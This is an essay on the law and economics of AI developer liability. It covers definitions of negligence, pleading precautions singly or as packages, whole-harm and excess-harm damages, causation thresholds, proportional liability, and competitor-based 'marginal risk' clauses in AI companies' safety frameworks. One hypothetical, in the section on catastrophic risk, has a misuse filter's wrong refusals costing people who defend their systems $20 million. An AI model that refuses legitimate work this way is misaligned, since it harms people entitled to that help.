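Economists have defined negligence in two ways. Under the usual definition, a party is negligent if it takes less than due care, the level of care that minimises the sum of precaution costs and expected harm. Under Grady's definition, a party is negligent if it omitted any precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. *A Note on the Logical Relationship between Two Different Notions of Negligence* (Satish Jain, 2012) shows that in general neither definition implies the other.

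The definitions can give different results when the victim could also have reduced the risk. Suppose a model might help criminals attack a software company. The company can protect itself with a $4 million patch, and the developer can add a $5 million safeguard.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $12M | $12M |
| Software company only | $4M | $3M | $7M |
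| Developer only | $5M | $3M | $8M |
| Both | $9M | $1M | $10M |

Society does best if only the company acts, so due care for the developer means adding no safeguard. If the court uses this definition, the developer is never negligent. The company then bears its own losses and buys the patch, because $7 million is less than $12 million.

Suppose the court looks for a cost-justified step instead. If the company doesn't patch, the developer's safeguard would have cost $5 million and prevented $9 million of harm, so the developer is negligent and pays for the losses. The company is then better off not patching. A developer that expects this will add the safeguard, and the total cost will be $8 million instead of $7 million.

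The problem extends beyond the software example. Kundu and Pal (2020), in *On the Choice of Liability Rules*, report Jain's 2006 proof that if negligence means omitting some cost-justified precaution, no liability rule leads to the efficient outcome in every case. A court could fix the software example by letting the developer point to the company's own carelessness, but the theorem implies that this rule must fail in some other case. Kundu and Pal then compared no liability, strict liability and negligence, along with versions of the last two that take account of the victim's carelessness, to see whether some rules fail less often than others. No rule was at least as good as another in every case, so efficiency alone couldn't determine which to choose.

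This matters less for the catastrophe in the main example. Its victims can't do anything to prevent it, so they can't make the developer negligent by neglecting their own precautions. A developer that has taken both A and B has omitted no worthwhile step, and any other developer has omitted at least one, so both definitions give the same result.

Courts also have good practical reasons to look for omitted steps. Kundu and Pal explain that, to find the level of due care, a court would have to collect and process information about everyone's costs and expected losses. If it looks for an omitted step instead, each side tries to prove the other's mistakes and the court acts as a neutral referee, which suits the adversarial system and may cost much less. The saving could be especially large for AI. A judge working out due care for a frontier model would have to consider every safety measure a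 laboratory could take and how the measures affect one another. To decide whether the developer should have had a particular filter, the judge needs to estimate what it would have cost and how much risk it would have removed, though the risk reduction may still be very hard to estimate.

Under conditions that Jain thinks most litigated cases meet, a party that falls short of due care has also omitted a cost-justified step, so a party that omitted no such step probably took due care. A finding of negligence is weaker evidence that a party lacked due care, because a party can omit a cost-justified step and still have taken due care, as the developer in the software example does when the company fails to patch.

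### Precautions judged together or singly

A plaintiff who can choose which step to plead can also choose its size. Fennell illustrates this with a cricket club that has no fence. A ball flies out at a height of seven feet ten inches and kills a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and prevented $1,200 of expected harm, so the club seems negligent. But the first six feet would have cost $800 and prevented $1,100, while the last two would have cost $200 and prevented only $100. Due care therefore required a six-foot fence, which this ball would have cleared.

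If the club may split the fence in two, it escapes liability, because the lower part it was negligent not to build wouldn't have stopped the ball, and the upper part that would have stopped it wasn't worth building. Fennell, following Grady, would let the pedestrian's family treat the fence as one precaution, provided that the whole fence was worth its cost and would have prevented the accident. The family couldn't do this if the club had already built six feet, because they could then plead only the last two feet. A plaintiff can therefore plead a higher total level of care against a defendant who took less.

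In the AI example, A, B and C together would cost $80 million and prevent $80 million in harm. The package fails the test because its cost must be lower than the harm it prevents. If the delay cost $45 million instead of $50 million, the package would cost $75 million and pass. A plaintiff could then plead all three against a developer that had done nothing, for an increment of $80 million, even though the delay by itself would still cost more than the harm it prevents. If the developer had already installed the filter, B and C together would cost $65 million and prevent $40 million, so the plaintiff would have to plead B alone.

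Fennell's reason for holding a developer to a step that due care didn't require is that developers don't know exactly how much care a court will demand. One that takes C to be safe spends $50 million to prevent $10 million of harm for which it would have owed nothing. One that takes too little care keeps the money it saves. If the only penalty for falling short is liability for the harm that due care would have prevented, developers will tend to take too little care, and allowing packages makes falling short more expensive.

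A package can include only steps so closely related that it would typically be hard to tell which of them would have made the difference. Fennell says a plaintiff couldn't join the cricket club's failure to maintain its car's brakes to its failure to build a thirty-foot fence. A filter and a system that reviews what gets past it probably belong in one package. A filter and a long delay for testing seem less closely related, unless the tests were meant to find out whether the filter worked.

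Packages also matter when precautions are substitutes, so their effects don't simply add up as those of A and B did. Suppose the developer could filter users' requests or monitor the model's answers. Each system costs $10 million and on its own would prevent $40 million of expected harm, but they catch mostly the same misuse, so both together would prevent only $45 million. Having neither is negligent, but adding the two increments for a total of $80 million would count most of the harm twice. A plaintiff who pleads one system gets an increment of $40 million, and one who pleads both as a package gets $45 million, even though the second system would cost $10 million and prevent only $5 million more.

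The developer might try to use the choice between substitutes as a defence. Fennell imagines a motel that could have met its duty by keeping a life buoy beside the pool or by lending out life jackets, but did neither. A guest who always wore a life jacket when he could get one drowns while swimming alone, with nobody to throw him a buoy. In her view, the motel shouldn't be able to escape liability by saying it would have chosen the buoy. Likewise, a developer with neither a filter nor a monitor shouldn't be able to say, after the attack, that it would have chosen whichever system would have missed it. If it had installed the monitor, however, it would have a good defence, since adding the filter as well would have cost more than it was worth.

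Sometimes the better step replaces something the defendant did. In another of Fennell's examples, a barge company employs a daytime bargee for $100, and the barge breaks loose at night. Adding a night bargee would cost another $100 and prevent only $85 of harm. But replacing the daytime bargee with one who lived on board would prevent the same $85 of harm and cost $180, only $80 more than the company already spends. The company can therefore defeat a claim that it should have hired a second bargee, but not a claim that it should have hired one who lived on board instead. Similarly, a developer whose staff review suspicious accounts during office hours could face the argument that it should have replaced that review with a system that runs all night. The baseline is then the developer's actual conduct with one part replaced.

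### Withholding the model as a precaution

If a plaintiff could plead that the developer should never have released the model, the negligence baseline would become no deployment. Courts generally don't allow that claim, just as they don't usually ask whether someone drove too much. Fennell adds that courts seldom question a choice between accepted procedures, even if one is inherently riskier, and look instead for errors in carrying out the procedure. A court might likewise not question a decision to release a model in the usual way, and look instead for errors in carrying out the release.

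Suppose courts did allow the argument. The release from the previous section is worth $45 million to the developer and $40 million to others before the cost of precautions. If we ignore the rivals for now, withholding the model would sacrifice $85 million of benefits and prevent $100 million of expected harm. Withholding therefore passes the Hand formula when compared with the careless release, and the increment is $100 million, as it would be under strict liability. But a careful release would leave society $25 million better off than no release.

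A developer that took precautions A and B could defend itself against a claim that it should have withheld the model. Withholding the model would give up $85 million of benefits and save the $30 million cost of the precautions, for a net burden of $55 million. The claim fails because that burden exceeds the remaining $30 million of expected harm that withholding would prevent.

In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a California case with a similar structure, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor a sign saying there was none. In Fennell's invented figures, a sign costs $100 and prevents $120 of harm, while a lifeguard costs $500 and prevents $510. A motel with a sign can show that replacing it with a lifeguard would cost $400 more and prevent only $390 more harm. A motel with neither can't make that argument, because a lifeguard would prevent $10 more harm than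 it costs. Similarly, a careless developer couldn't answer the claim that it should not have released its model by pointing to a careful release it never made.

The argument would also apply to some careful developers. If the release is worth $45 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else, and the developer has budgeted for A and B, withholding it sacrifices only $15 million and prevents $30 million. The negligence claim would then stop an activity that isn't worth its residual risk, which is what Shavell wants strict liability to do. But a court would have to estimate the model's total value, and the verdict could easily depend on that estimate. If the release in the earlier case had been worth $110 million instead of $85 million, the claim would have failed even against the careless developer.

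Negligence law can keep a developer out of the market even if nobody pleads non-release. As Fennell explains, courts mostly hold people to the same standard whatever their abilities, so an unusually clumsy person pays for accidents he couldn't help causing, and may give up the activity as a result. A small laboratory without the expertise to build an adequate filter would be in the same position. It could release its model and pay for the harm the filter would have prevented, or stay out of the market.

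A plaintiff has a better chance arguing that the developer should have delayed the model than that it should never have released it, because a delay sacrifices only part of a release's value. Much depends on what the developer knew. In *Parsons v. Crown Disposal Co.*, a noisy garbage truck frightened a horse, which threw its rider. The California Supreme Court thought it too burdensome to change the collection hours or close off the area. But as Grady reads the decision, the case would have been different if the driver had seen the horse, because he could easily have waited. In the AI example, Delay C fails. But if a test shortly before launch had revealed a flaw, and the same delay would have reduced the probability of catastrophe by 6 in 100,000, it would have prevented $60 million in expected harm at a cost of $50 million, and so passed.

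The baseline in that case is the same release a few months later, which is still far from no deployment, though a longer necessary delay would bring it closer. If nobody knows how to fix the flaw, requiring the developer to wait for a fix may amount to forbidding the release.

### Alternative designs in product liability

In product liability, the counterpart of the untaken precaution is the reasonable alternative design, a safer version of the product that the manufacturer could have made instead. A court that treated a model as a product might use this comparison. Grady quotes a California instruction under which jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible when the product was made, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the consumer. Judges therefore ask jurors in such cases to do much of the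 cost-benefit analysis that they don't ask jurors to do in ordinary negligence cases.

In a design claim, the comparison world contains the same product with a different design. In the AI example, a model with a filter is a plausible alternative design, and the increment is $40 million. Access checks and delays affect who can use the model and when, rather than its design, so a plaintiff might have to bring complaints about their absence as negligence claims. Withholding the model isn't a design either, so a design claim is harder to turn into a comparison with no deployment than a negligence claim would be if courts accepted non-release as a precaution.

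By contrast, manufacturers are strictly liable for manufacturing defects. If a bottle leaves the factory with a crack, the manufacturer is liable even if better quality control would have cost more than it was worth. Fennell would extend strict liability to automated processes that make errors at predictable rates. A plaintiff might argue that a harmful answer from a generally well-designed model is like the cracked bottle. If a court agreed, the developer would be liable for residual risk too. But a cracked bottle differs from the others on the production line, whereas a developer's customers usually all use the same model, so its harmful answers look more like the result of its design.

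## Does a negligent developer pay for all of its risk or only the excess?

A court that finds a developer negligent must still decide how much of the harm the developer has to pay for. Under the whole-harm reading of the negligence rule, the developer pays for all the harm its model does, including harm that due care would not have prevented. Under the excess-harm reading, it pays only for the harm that due care would have prevented.

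Suppose the developer in the invented example has installed the filter (precaution A) but not the access checks (precaution B), so its risk is 6 in 100,000. If courts could somehow collect for a catastrophe, its expected charge would be $60 million on the whole-harm reading. It would be $30 million on the excess-harm reading, because due care would still have left a risk of 3 in 100,000. If the developer adds B, it is no longer negligent and the charge falls to zero on both readings.

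The whole-harm and excess-harm readings use different baselines. Singh (2012), in *'Full' Compensation Criteria in the Law of Torts*, traces both to the principle that damages should put a victim back in the position he was in before the tort. The whole-harm reading compares the careless injurer with one who did nothing. The victim would then have borne no loss, so damages cover everything. The excess-harm reading compares him with an injurer who took due care. The victim would still have faced some risk, so damages exclude that part. In Singh's example, spending 1 on care lowers the chance of an accident from two thirds to one third, and the accident costs 12. A careless injurer's expected liability is 8 on the whole-harm reading and 4 on the excess-harm reading. For an AI developer, the whole-harm reading amounts to a no-deployment baseline that courts apply only if the developer was careless.

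### Kahan's correction

For years most economic models of negligence used the whole-harm reading without defending it. Kahan (1989), in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*, argued that this misstated the law, because a negligent injurer isn't liable for accidents that would have happened even if he had taken due care. Ben-Shahar gives the example of *City of Piqua v. Morris* (1918), in which the defendant hadn't taken sufficient measures against floods. The flood was so severe that proper measures would also have failed, so the defendant's carelessness made no difference.

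The whole-harm reading also makes an injurer's liability jump as soon as he falls slightly short of due care. In the stadium example, an owner who built the fence one inch too low would owe for every ball that flew over and hurt someone. On the excess-harm reading, his liability starts near zero and grows as the fence gets shorter.

Kahan found that injurers still take efficient care when they pay only for the excess. According to Ben-Shahar, economists long overlooked the error of assuming that they pay for all of the risk because it doesn't change the result in a model where courts make no mistakes. An injurer who can avoid all liability by taking due care will do so whether a negligent injurer would pay for all of the risk or only the excess.

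### The effect of subtracting a fixed baseline

The excess-harm charge is the model's expected harm minus a fixed amount, which is $30 million in the example. Let *h(s)* be the expected harm with precautions *s*, and let *b* be the fixed amount. If the developer adds a precaution and so moves from *s* to *s′*, it saves

*[h(s) − b] − [h(s′) − b] = h(s) − h(s′)*

The same baseline is subtracted whether or not the developer takes a precaution, so the precaution lowers the charge by exactly the harm it prevents. Once the charge reaches zero, further precautions save the developer nothing.

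| Precautions taken | Charge under strict liability | Charge under negligence, whole-harm | Charge under negligence, excess-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100M | $100M | $70M |
| A | $60M | $60M | $30M |
| A and B | $30M | $0 | $0 |
| A, B and C | $20M | $0 | $0 |

Adding A saves the developer $40 million in every column. Adding B saves $30 million under strict liability and on the excess-harm reading, and $60 million on the whole-harm reading. Since B costs $20 million, the developer adds it in all three cases. The developer never adds C, which costs more than it saves.

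The baseline does affect care if a court sets it too high. Suppose the court subtracted $50 million instead of $30 million. The charge would be $50 million with no precautions and $10 million with A, so A would still save the developer $40 million. But adding B could save only the remaining $10 million, which is less than B costs, so the developer would take only A.

Otherwise, a fixed baseline mainly affects whether the developer deploys at all. Negligence subtracts the $30 million of residual risk, so a careful release is profitable at any value above $30 million, compared with $60 million under strict liability. The two readings of negligence give the same result here, because a careful developer pays no damages under either.

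The whole-harm and excess-harm readings give different results for a developer that can't take due care. Suppose a small laboratory can build the filter for $10 million but can't run the access checks. Releasing its model would cost $70 million in total, counting the filter and $60 million of expected harm. The laboratory would release a model worth more than $70 million to it on the whole-harm reading, but the threshold falls to $40 million on the excess-harm reading. In that case it would release a model worth $50 million to it, even though that model should stay unreleased if nobody else benefits.

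### Uncertainty about which reading applies

In *Uncertainty Regarding Interpretation of the "Negligence Rule" and Its Implications*, Jain (2016) proves that both readings are efficient, meaning that they lead injurers and victims to take the precautions with the lowest total cost. His proof relies on the same cancellation. When an injurer takes less than due care, the difference between the two readings doesn't depend on how much care he takes.

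But Jain also shows that when victims can protect themselves too, the outcome can be inefficient if people don't know which reading a court will use. Suppose a software company can install a $4 million patch and a developer can add a $5 million safeguard, but each is nearly useless without the other. Expected harm is $12 million if neither acts, $11 million if only one does, and $1 million if both do. Total cost is lowest, at $10 million, when both act, so due care requires the developer to add the safeguard.

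Suppose the company is sure that the court will use the whole-harm reading. If it expects the developer to be careless, it also expects full compensation, so it skips the patch. The developer is sure that the court will use the excess-harm reading. If it expects no patch, its safeguard would prevent only $1 million of harm, so it would rather pay $1 million in damages than spend $5 million on the safeguard. Neither acts, and the total cost is $12 million.

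If the developer and the company had expected the same reading, one of them would have taken a precaution. Under the whole-harm reading, the developer would have faced a $12 million charge and added the safeguard. Under the excess-harm reading, the company would have had to bear $11 million of its own losses and would have bought the patch to avoid them.

Jain's general condition for an efficient outcome in every case is that the injurer must think the whole-harm reading at least as likely as the victim does. The parties' beliefs don't matter if neither side's precautions make the other's more effective and a single combination of precautions has the lowest cost. The catastrophe in the main example meets both conditions, since its victims can't protect themselves. Inefficiency is more likely for ordinary harms to businesses that share responsibility for security with an AI developer.

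### Uncertainty about due care

A developer may also be unsure how much care a court will require. Suppose it has taken A and B, which leaves a risk of 3 in 100,000, but thinks there is an even chance that a court will also require C. On the whole-harm reading, it expects to pay half of $30 million, or $15 million. On the excess-harm reading, a court that required C would make the developer pay only for the 1 in 100,000 risk that C would have removed, so it expects to pay half of $10 million, or $5 million.

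At its original price of $50 million, C is not worth buying on either reading. But suppose C cost $12 million. Society would still be better off without it, because it prevents only $10 million of harm. The developer would buy it anyway on the whole-harm reading, to escape the $15 million charge, but would not buy it on the excess-harm reading.

This advantage may shrink when injurers also choose how much of the activity to do. In *Causation and Incentives to Choose Levels of Care and Activity*, Tabbach (2008) found that injurers still comply with a standard set slightly above the efficient level.

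A gradual charge also helps when developers have different costs. Suppose access checks would cost one laboratory $40 million, but courts expect them from everyone because a typical developer could run them for $20 million. If the laboratory already has the filter, the checks would prevent only $30 million of harm. Under the whole-harm reading, the laboratory buys the checks because it would otherwise expect to pay $60 million. Under the excess-harm reading, it skips them and expects to pay $30 million, which is also cheaper for society. Miceli (2006) argues more generally, in *On Negligence Rules and Self-Selection*, that a sudden jump in liability pushes people with different costs towards the same level of care, while a gradual increase lets each choose a level closer to what is efficient for them.

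The excess-harm reading looks better so far, but these examples assume that negligent developers always pay. Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, argues that a negligent party should pay for any harm that would not have occurred without its activity, because negligent parties often escape paying under the excess-harm reading. It can be hard to prove that a speeding car would have missed a pedestrian at a reasonable speed, but it is usually easy to prove that it would have missed her if the driver had not been driving.

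Shavell's proposal would lead to the same behaviour as the existing rule if victims always won the cases they should win, but to more care if some negligent parties escape liability. As calculated earlier, on the excess-harm reading, a developer with only the filter adds access checks only if it thinks its chance of having to pay is above two thirds. If it would have to pay for all $60 million, a chance above one third is enough. Shavell also proves that harmful activities that aren't worth their cost go ahead at least as often under the existing rule as under his proposal.

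The better reading therefore depends on which mistakes are more common. If courts tend to demand precautions that aren't worth taking, the excess-harm reading limits the effect of those mistakes. If negligent developers tend to escape liability, the whole-harm reading makes up for some of what is missing. The second problem seems more serious for AI catastrophes, where evidence may be poor and the defendant can't pay the full loss. Hylton's *Causation and Care in Tort Law* gives another reason for caution about general claims, because it finds that the causation requirement can lead to too much care or too little, depending on the probabilities of the other events that affect whether an accident happens.

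### The more-likely-than-not rule

The excess-harm charge is an average over many possible injuries, but a court decides one injury at a time. In a civil case, the plaintiff must show that the missing precaution would more likely than not (a probability above 50%) have prevented her injury.

Suppose a developer took no precautions and an attacker used its model to injure someone. Suppose also that the only evidence about causation is how much each precaution would have reduced the risk of such an injury, in the same proportions as in the main example. Due care would have lowered that risk from 10 to 3, a reduction of 70%, so a plaintiff who pleads both omissions has shown causation and recovers in full. If she pleads only the missing filter, the reduction is 40%, and if she pleads only the missing access checks, it is 30%. In either case she recovers nothing, although both omissions were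 negligent.

The developer that installed only the filter does even better. Access checks would have cut its risk from 6 to 3, so the chance that omitting them caused the harm is exactly 50%. The plaintiff recovers nothing, because the chance must be more than 50%.

The next table gives the expected charge for the catastrophe if courts relied only on these percentages and could collect the damages. The last column uses proportional liability, under which a defendant pays damages equal to the harm multiplied by the probability that its negligence caused it.

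| Precautions taken | Omission pleaded | Risk it would have removed | Charge under the 50% threshold | Charge under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 70% | $100M | $70M |
| None | A only | 40% | $0 | $40M |
| None | B only | 30% | $0 | $30M |
| A | B | 50% | $0 | $30M |

In the first row, the threshold makes the developer pay the whole-harm charge, which includes the 30% of cases in which due care would not have helped. In the last row, the developer pays nothing. A developer that expects this will install the filter, which saves it $100 million, but will have no reason to add access checks.

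Better evidence would solve the problem. If courts could tell from logs which attacks A or B would have stopped, plaintiffs would win exactly those cases. The expected charge would then be $70 million for a developer with no precautions and $30 million for one with only the filter, the same as under the excess-harm reading.

*Misalignments in Tort Law* (Porat 2011) describes a hospital unit whose patients have an average 30% chance of recovery. If a doctor treats a patient there negligently and the patient doesn't recover, the patient probably wouldn't have recovered anyway, so the doctor very rarely pays. Yet courts count the danger to these patients when deciding how carefully doctors should have treated them. Porat calls this a misalignment between the risks a court counts in setting the standard of care and the risks for which a negligent defendant pays.

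The threshold doesn't always cause a misalignment. If a defendant faced as many cases at 70% as at 30%, and as many at 60% as at 40%, it would overpay in some and underpay in others, and the errors would cancel. But Porat notes that the misalignment returns if the defendant can tell in advance which side of 50% a case will fall on, as an AI developer might from its own safety tests.

### The case for and against proportional liability

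Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, shows how a threshold can discourage care when a harm might have had another cause. In one example, an accident costs 1,000. Natural causes have a 30% chance of producing one, and a careless injurer adds another 3%. Spending 18 on care would cut his contribution to 1% and reduce expected losses by 20. But half of the accidents he causes cannot be told apart from natural ones, and when the cause is unclear, the probability that he was responsible is only about 7%.

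Under a 50% threshold, the careless injurer pays only when he is clearly responsible. His expected liability is 15, so he doesn't spend 18 on care. Under proportional liability, he also pays about 7% of the loss in each doubtful case. That raises his expected liability to 30, so he takes care. An AI developer could be in a similar position if investigators often couldn't tell whether an attacker had relied on its model or on textbooks.

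The main argument for the threshold is that it produces smaller errors in individual cases, on average. Ben-Shahar, following the legal scholar David Kaye, gives the example of a $100 harm that a defendant has a 40% chance of having caused. If the defendant pays nothing, as it would under the threshold, it underpays by $100 in 40% of cases, for an average error of $40. If it pays $40 every time, it underpays by $60 in 40% of cases and overpays by $40 in the other 60%, for an average error of $48.

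Shavell answers that if the aim is to prevent accidents, the total a defendant expects to pay should match the harm it expects to cause, and errors in individual cases don't matter in themselves. That seems right when a charge is meant to influence a developer's decision before it releases a model. It is less persuasive when the charge is meant to do justice between one developer and one plaintiff, because proportional liability never sets the correct amount for either of them when the cause is uncertain.

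The threshold may also lead to better evidence. Ben-Shahar summarises an argument by the legal scholar Saul Levmore that plaintiffs who would otherwise get nothing have a strong reason to find out what happened. This argument is weaker for AI, because the developer usually holds the logs. If the developer expects the evidence to show a 40% chance that it caused the harm, the threshold gives it no reason to keep them. Porat and Alex Stein have suggested making the party that created the uncertainty, or could best have prevented it, pay for the injury. Under their proposal, a developer that deleted its logs could have to pay even though it remained uncertain whether it caused the harm.

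Proportional liability would probably cost more to run. Ben-Shahar lists three of Shavell's reasons: people could sue over weaker claims, they could sue more defendants in each case, and courts would have to settle on an exact probability instead of asking whether it exceeds 50%. For an AI model, a dispute over whether a filter would have stopped 35% or 45% of attacks could be long and expensive. Under the threshold rule, that dispute wouldn't matter because both figures are below 50%.

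American courts have used proportional liability in a few areas. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, couldn't show which of many manufacturers had made the pills. The California Supreme Court made each manufacturer liable in proportion to its share of the market. According to Porat, courts have rarely extended this approach beyond DES.

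Many courts also award partial damages when a doctor's negligence reduces a patient's chance of recovery. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative*, a drop in the chance of survival from 39% to 25% was enough to send the case to a jury. But Porat finds that courts award partial damages almost exclusively when the probability of causation is below 50%, and still award full damages above it. If courts treated AI developers this way, a developer with no precautions would expect to pay $100 million instead of $70 million. A developer with only the filter would owe $30 million if courts applied partial damages at exactly 50%, which would restore its reason to add access checks.

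### Catastrophic risk and Porat's misalignments

Defendants can also pay for too much risk, as in Porat's example of conduct that raises one risk while lowering another. Suppose the filter would have prevented $40 million of expected harm from attacks, but its wrong refusals would have cost people defending their systems $20 million. Omitting the filter would still be negligent, but on balance it would add only $20 million of expected harm. Porat says that courts ignore the reduced risk when they award damages, so the developer would pay for the full $40 million. He would cut the damages in proportion to the reduced risk, here by half.

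Porat considers overcharging the milder problem, because a defendant can escape the excessive charge by taking due care. Undercharging can remove the reason to take care. If a precaution costs 7 and prevents 10 of expected harm, but courts award only half the harm as damages, the injurer would rather pay 5 in expected damages than spend 7 on the precaution.

For an uninsurable harm, the undercharge could be far larger. A court could count the $1 trillion loss when deciding that a developer should have had access checks. In the example, the checks are worth their $20 million cost only because they remove a 3 in 100,000 chance of that loss. But if the developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion, the developer's expected liability with only the filter in place would be $600,000 on the whole-harm reading and $300,000 on the excess-harm reading. Neither amount would give it a financial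 reason to spend $20 million on access checks.

Courts could remove this misalignment by also ignoring the catastrophe when they set the standard of care, but that would make matters worse because omitting the access checks would no longer be negligent. Aligning the standard with the damages helps only if both include the catastrophic risk.

In a reply that Porat discusses, Geistfeld thinks misalignment is normal in tort law. His main example is wrongful death, where people have a duty to avoid killing others but most American states don't compensate for the victim's lost enjoyment of life. He suggests that punitive damages and criminal liability could fill the gap. Porat agrees that this is a misalignment but would usually rather correct the compensatory damages, and he notes that courts don't routinely use punishment to fill any of the gaps he describes.

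Correcting compensatory damages can't help with an uninsurable harm, because the developer couldn't pay for it anyway. Some scholars have proposed instead compensating people for exposure to a risk, whether or not it leads to harm. In the example, the developer with only the filter would pay $30 million for its excess risk while it was still solvent. But Ben-Shahar warns that people may not sue when each is entitled to only a fraction of the possible harm. If the risk fell equally on 300 million people, each would be owed 10 cents.

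## Can a developer measure its added risk against what other developers do?

Several of the largest AI companies have reserved the right, in their safety frameworks, to weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. These frameworks explain how a company will manage the most severe risks from its models, and thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors' models, though some only by implication.

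A company that measures its risk this way uses industry practice as its baseline. In the invented example, the careless developer's increment was $20 million against that baseline, compared with $70 million against a baseline of due care.

### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had a section called "Marginal risk" since April 2025. It says OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a system with a highly dangerous capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the other release would already have made severe harm more likely, which limits how much its own safeguards could achieve. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep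 its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

Anthropic began with a much narrower exception. In 2023 it said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, if that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate it.

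Meta put the comparison into its definition of a dangerous model. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, reports in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that Meta looks for "net new" outcomes that people couldn't already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. Oddly, if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model is critical under this test, because the scenario would still occur with the other company's model. Meta gave no detailed reason for choosing this test, and Williams and colleagues found it unclear how the company applies it.

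Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision, under which it may reduce protection against theft for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This provision is easier to defend than the others, because a thief who can download an equivalent model has little reason to steal one. Microsoft and Amazon compare the help a model gives with the help people can get from existing tools. Microsoft explicitly counts models that anyone can download among those tools, while Amazon mentions public research and internet search but doesn't say clearly whether other AI models count.

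To use one of these clauses honestly, a company has to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't yet established whether its own model had passed the threshold for stronger protections, and it would know less about a competitor's model. Competitors may also exaggerate their models' abilities in public and keep some of their safeguards secret. Both make competitors look more dangerous than they are, and commercial pressure gives a company a motive to believe that they are that dangerous. If the rivals in the example left a risk of 6 in 100,000 but the developer believed it was 8 in 100,000, the developer would report an increment of $20 million instead of the correct $40 million.

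### Revisions in 2026

Anthropic dropped its old clause when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but says it can't commit to following alone.

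*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes this as a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. Anthropic now begins with a lower level and will raise it if competitors do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The rewrite didn't weaken any safeguard already in place, but Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

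Anthropic can still argue that its contribution to risk is small because other companies' systems already pose similar risks, but it must now make that argument openly. If it concludes that the industry as a whole imposes a high level of risk, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument is a major part of the decision, the report must be approved by both the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it thinks the marginal risk is limited.

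Under the policy, comparisons with competitors can also require Anthropic to do more for safety. Two commitments apply to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. More generally, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

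Suppose a rival in the example introduces access checks (precaution B) for $20 million. A developer with a commitment like Anthropic's would try to do the same. But if every developer waits for another to go first, nobody introduces the checks, even though they would prevent $30 million of expected harm. A negligence plaintiff avoids this problem because she can plead a precaution that no company has taken.

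Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favourably. They thought the old clause would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, and that an open explanation was better than a promise the company was unlikely to keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent, and that Anthropic will mostly be evaluating itself.

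OpenAI may also change its clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious AI risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the framework to classify the company's new model's hacking abilities as "Critical", and linked to the update that had introduced the marginal-risk section. If the new version keeps that section, it will apply to more dangerous models than any OpenAI had when it wrote the clause.

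### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

When a company compares its model with "existing tools", readers need to know whether those tools include other AI models. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, define a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the riskiest models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

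The gap between these baselines grows as companies release more dangerous models. Suppose attackers have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a certain catastrophe without modern AI, and five companies then release models in turn, each raising the chance by 2 in 100,000.

| Models released | Chance of catastrophe (per 100,000) | Latest model's increment, post-AI baseline | Latest model's increment, pre-AI baseline |
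|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | – |
| One | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Three | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Four | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Five | 11 | 2 | 10 |

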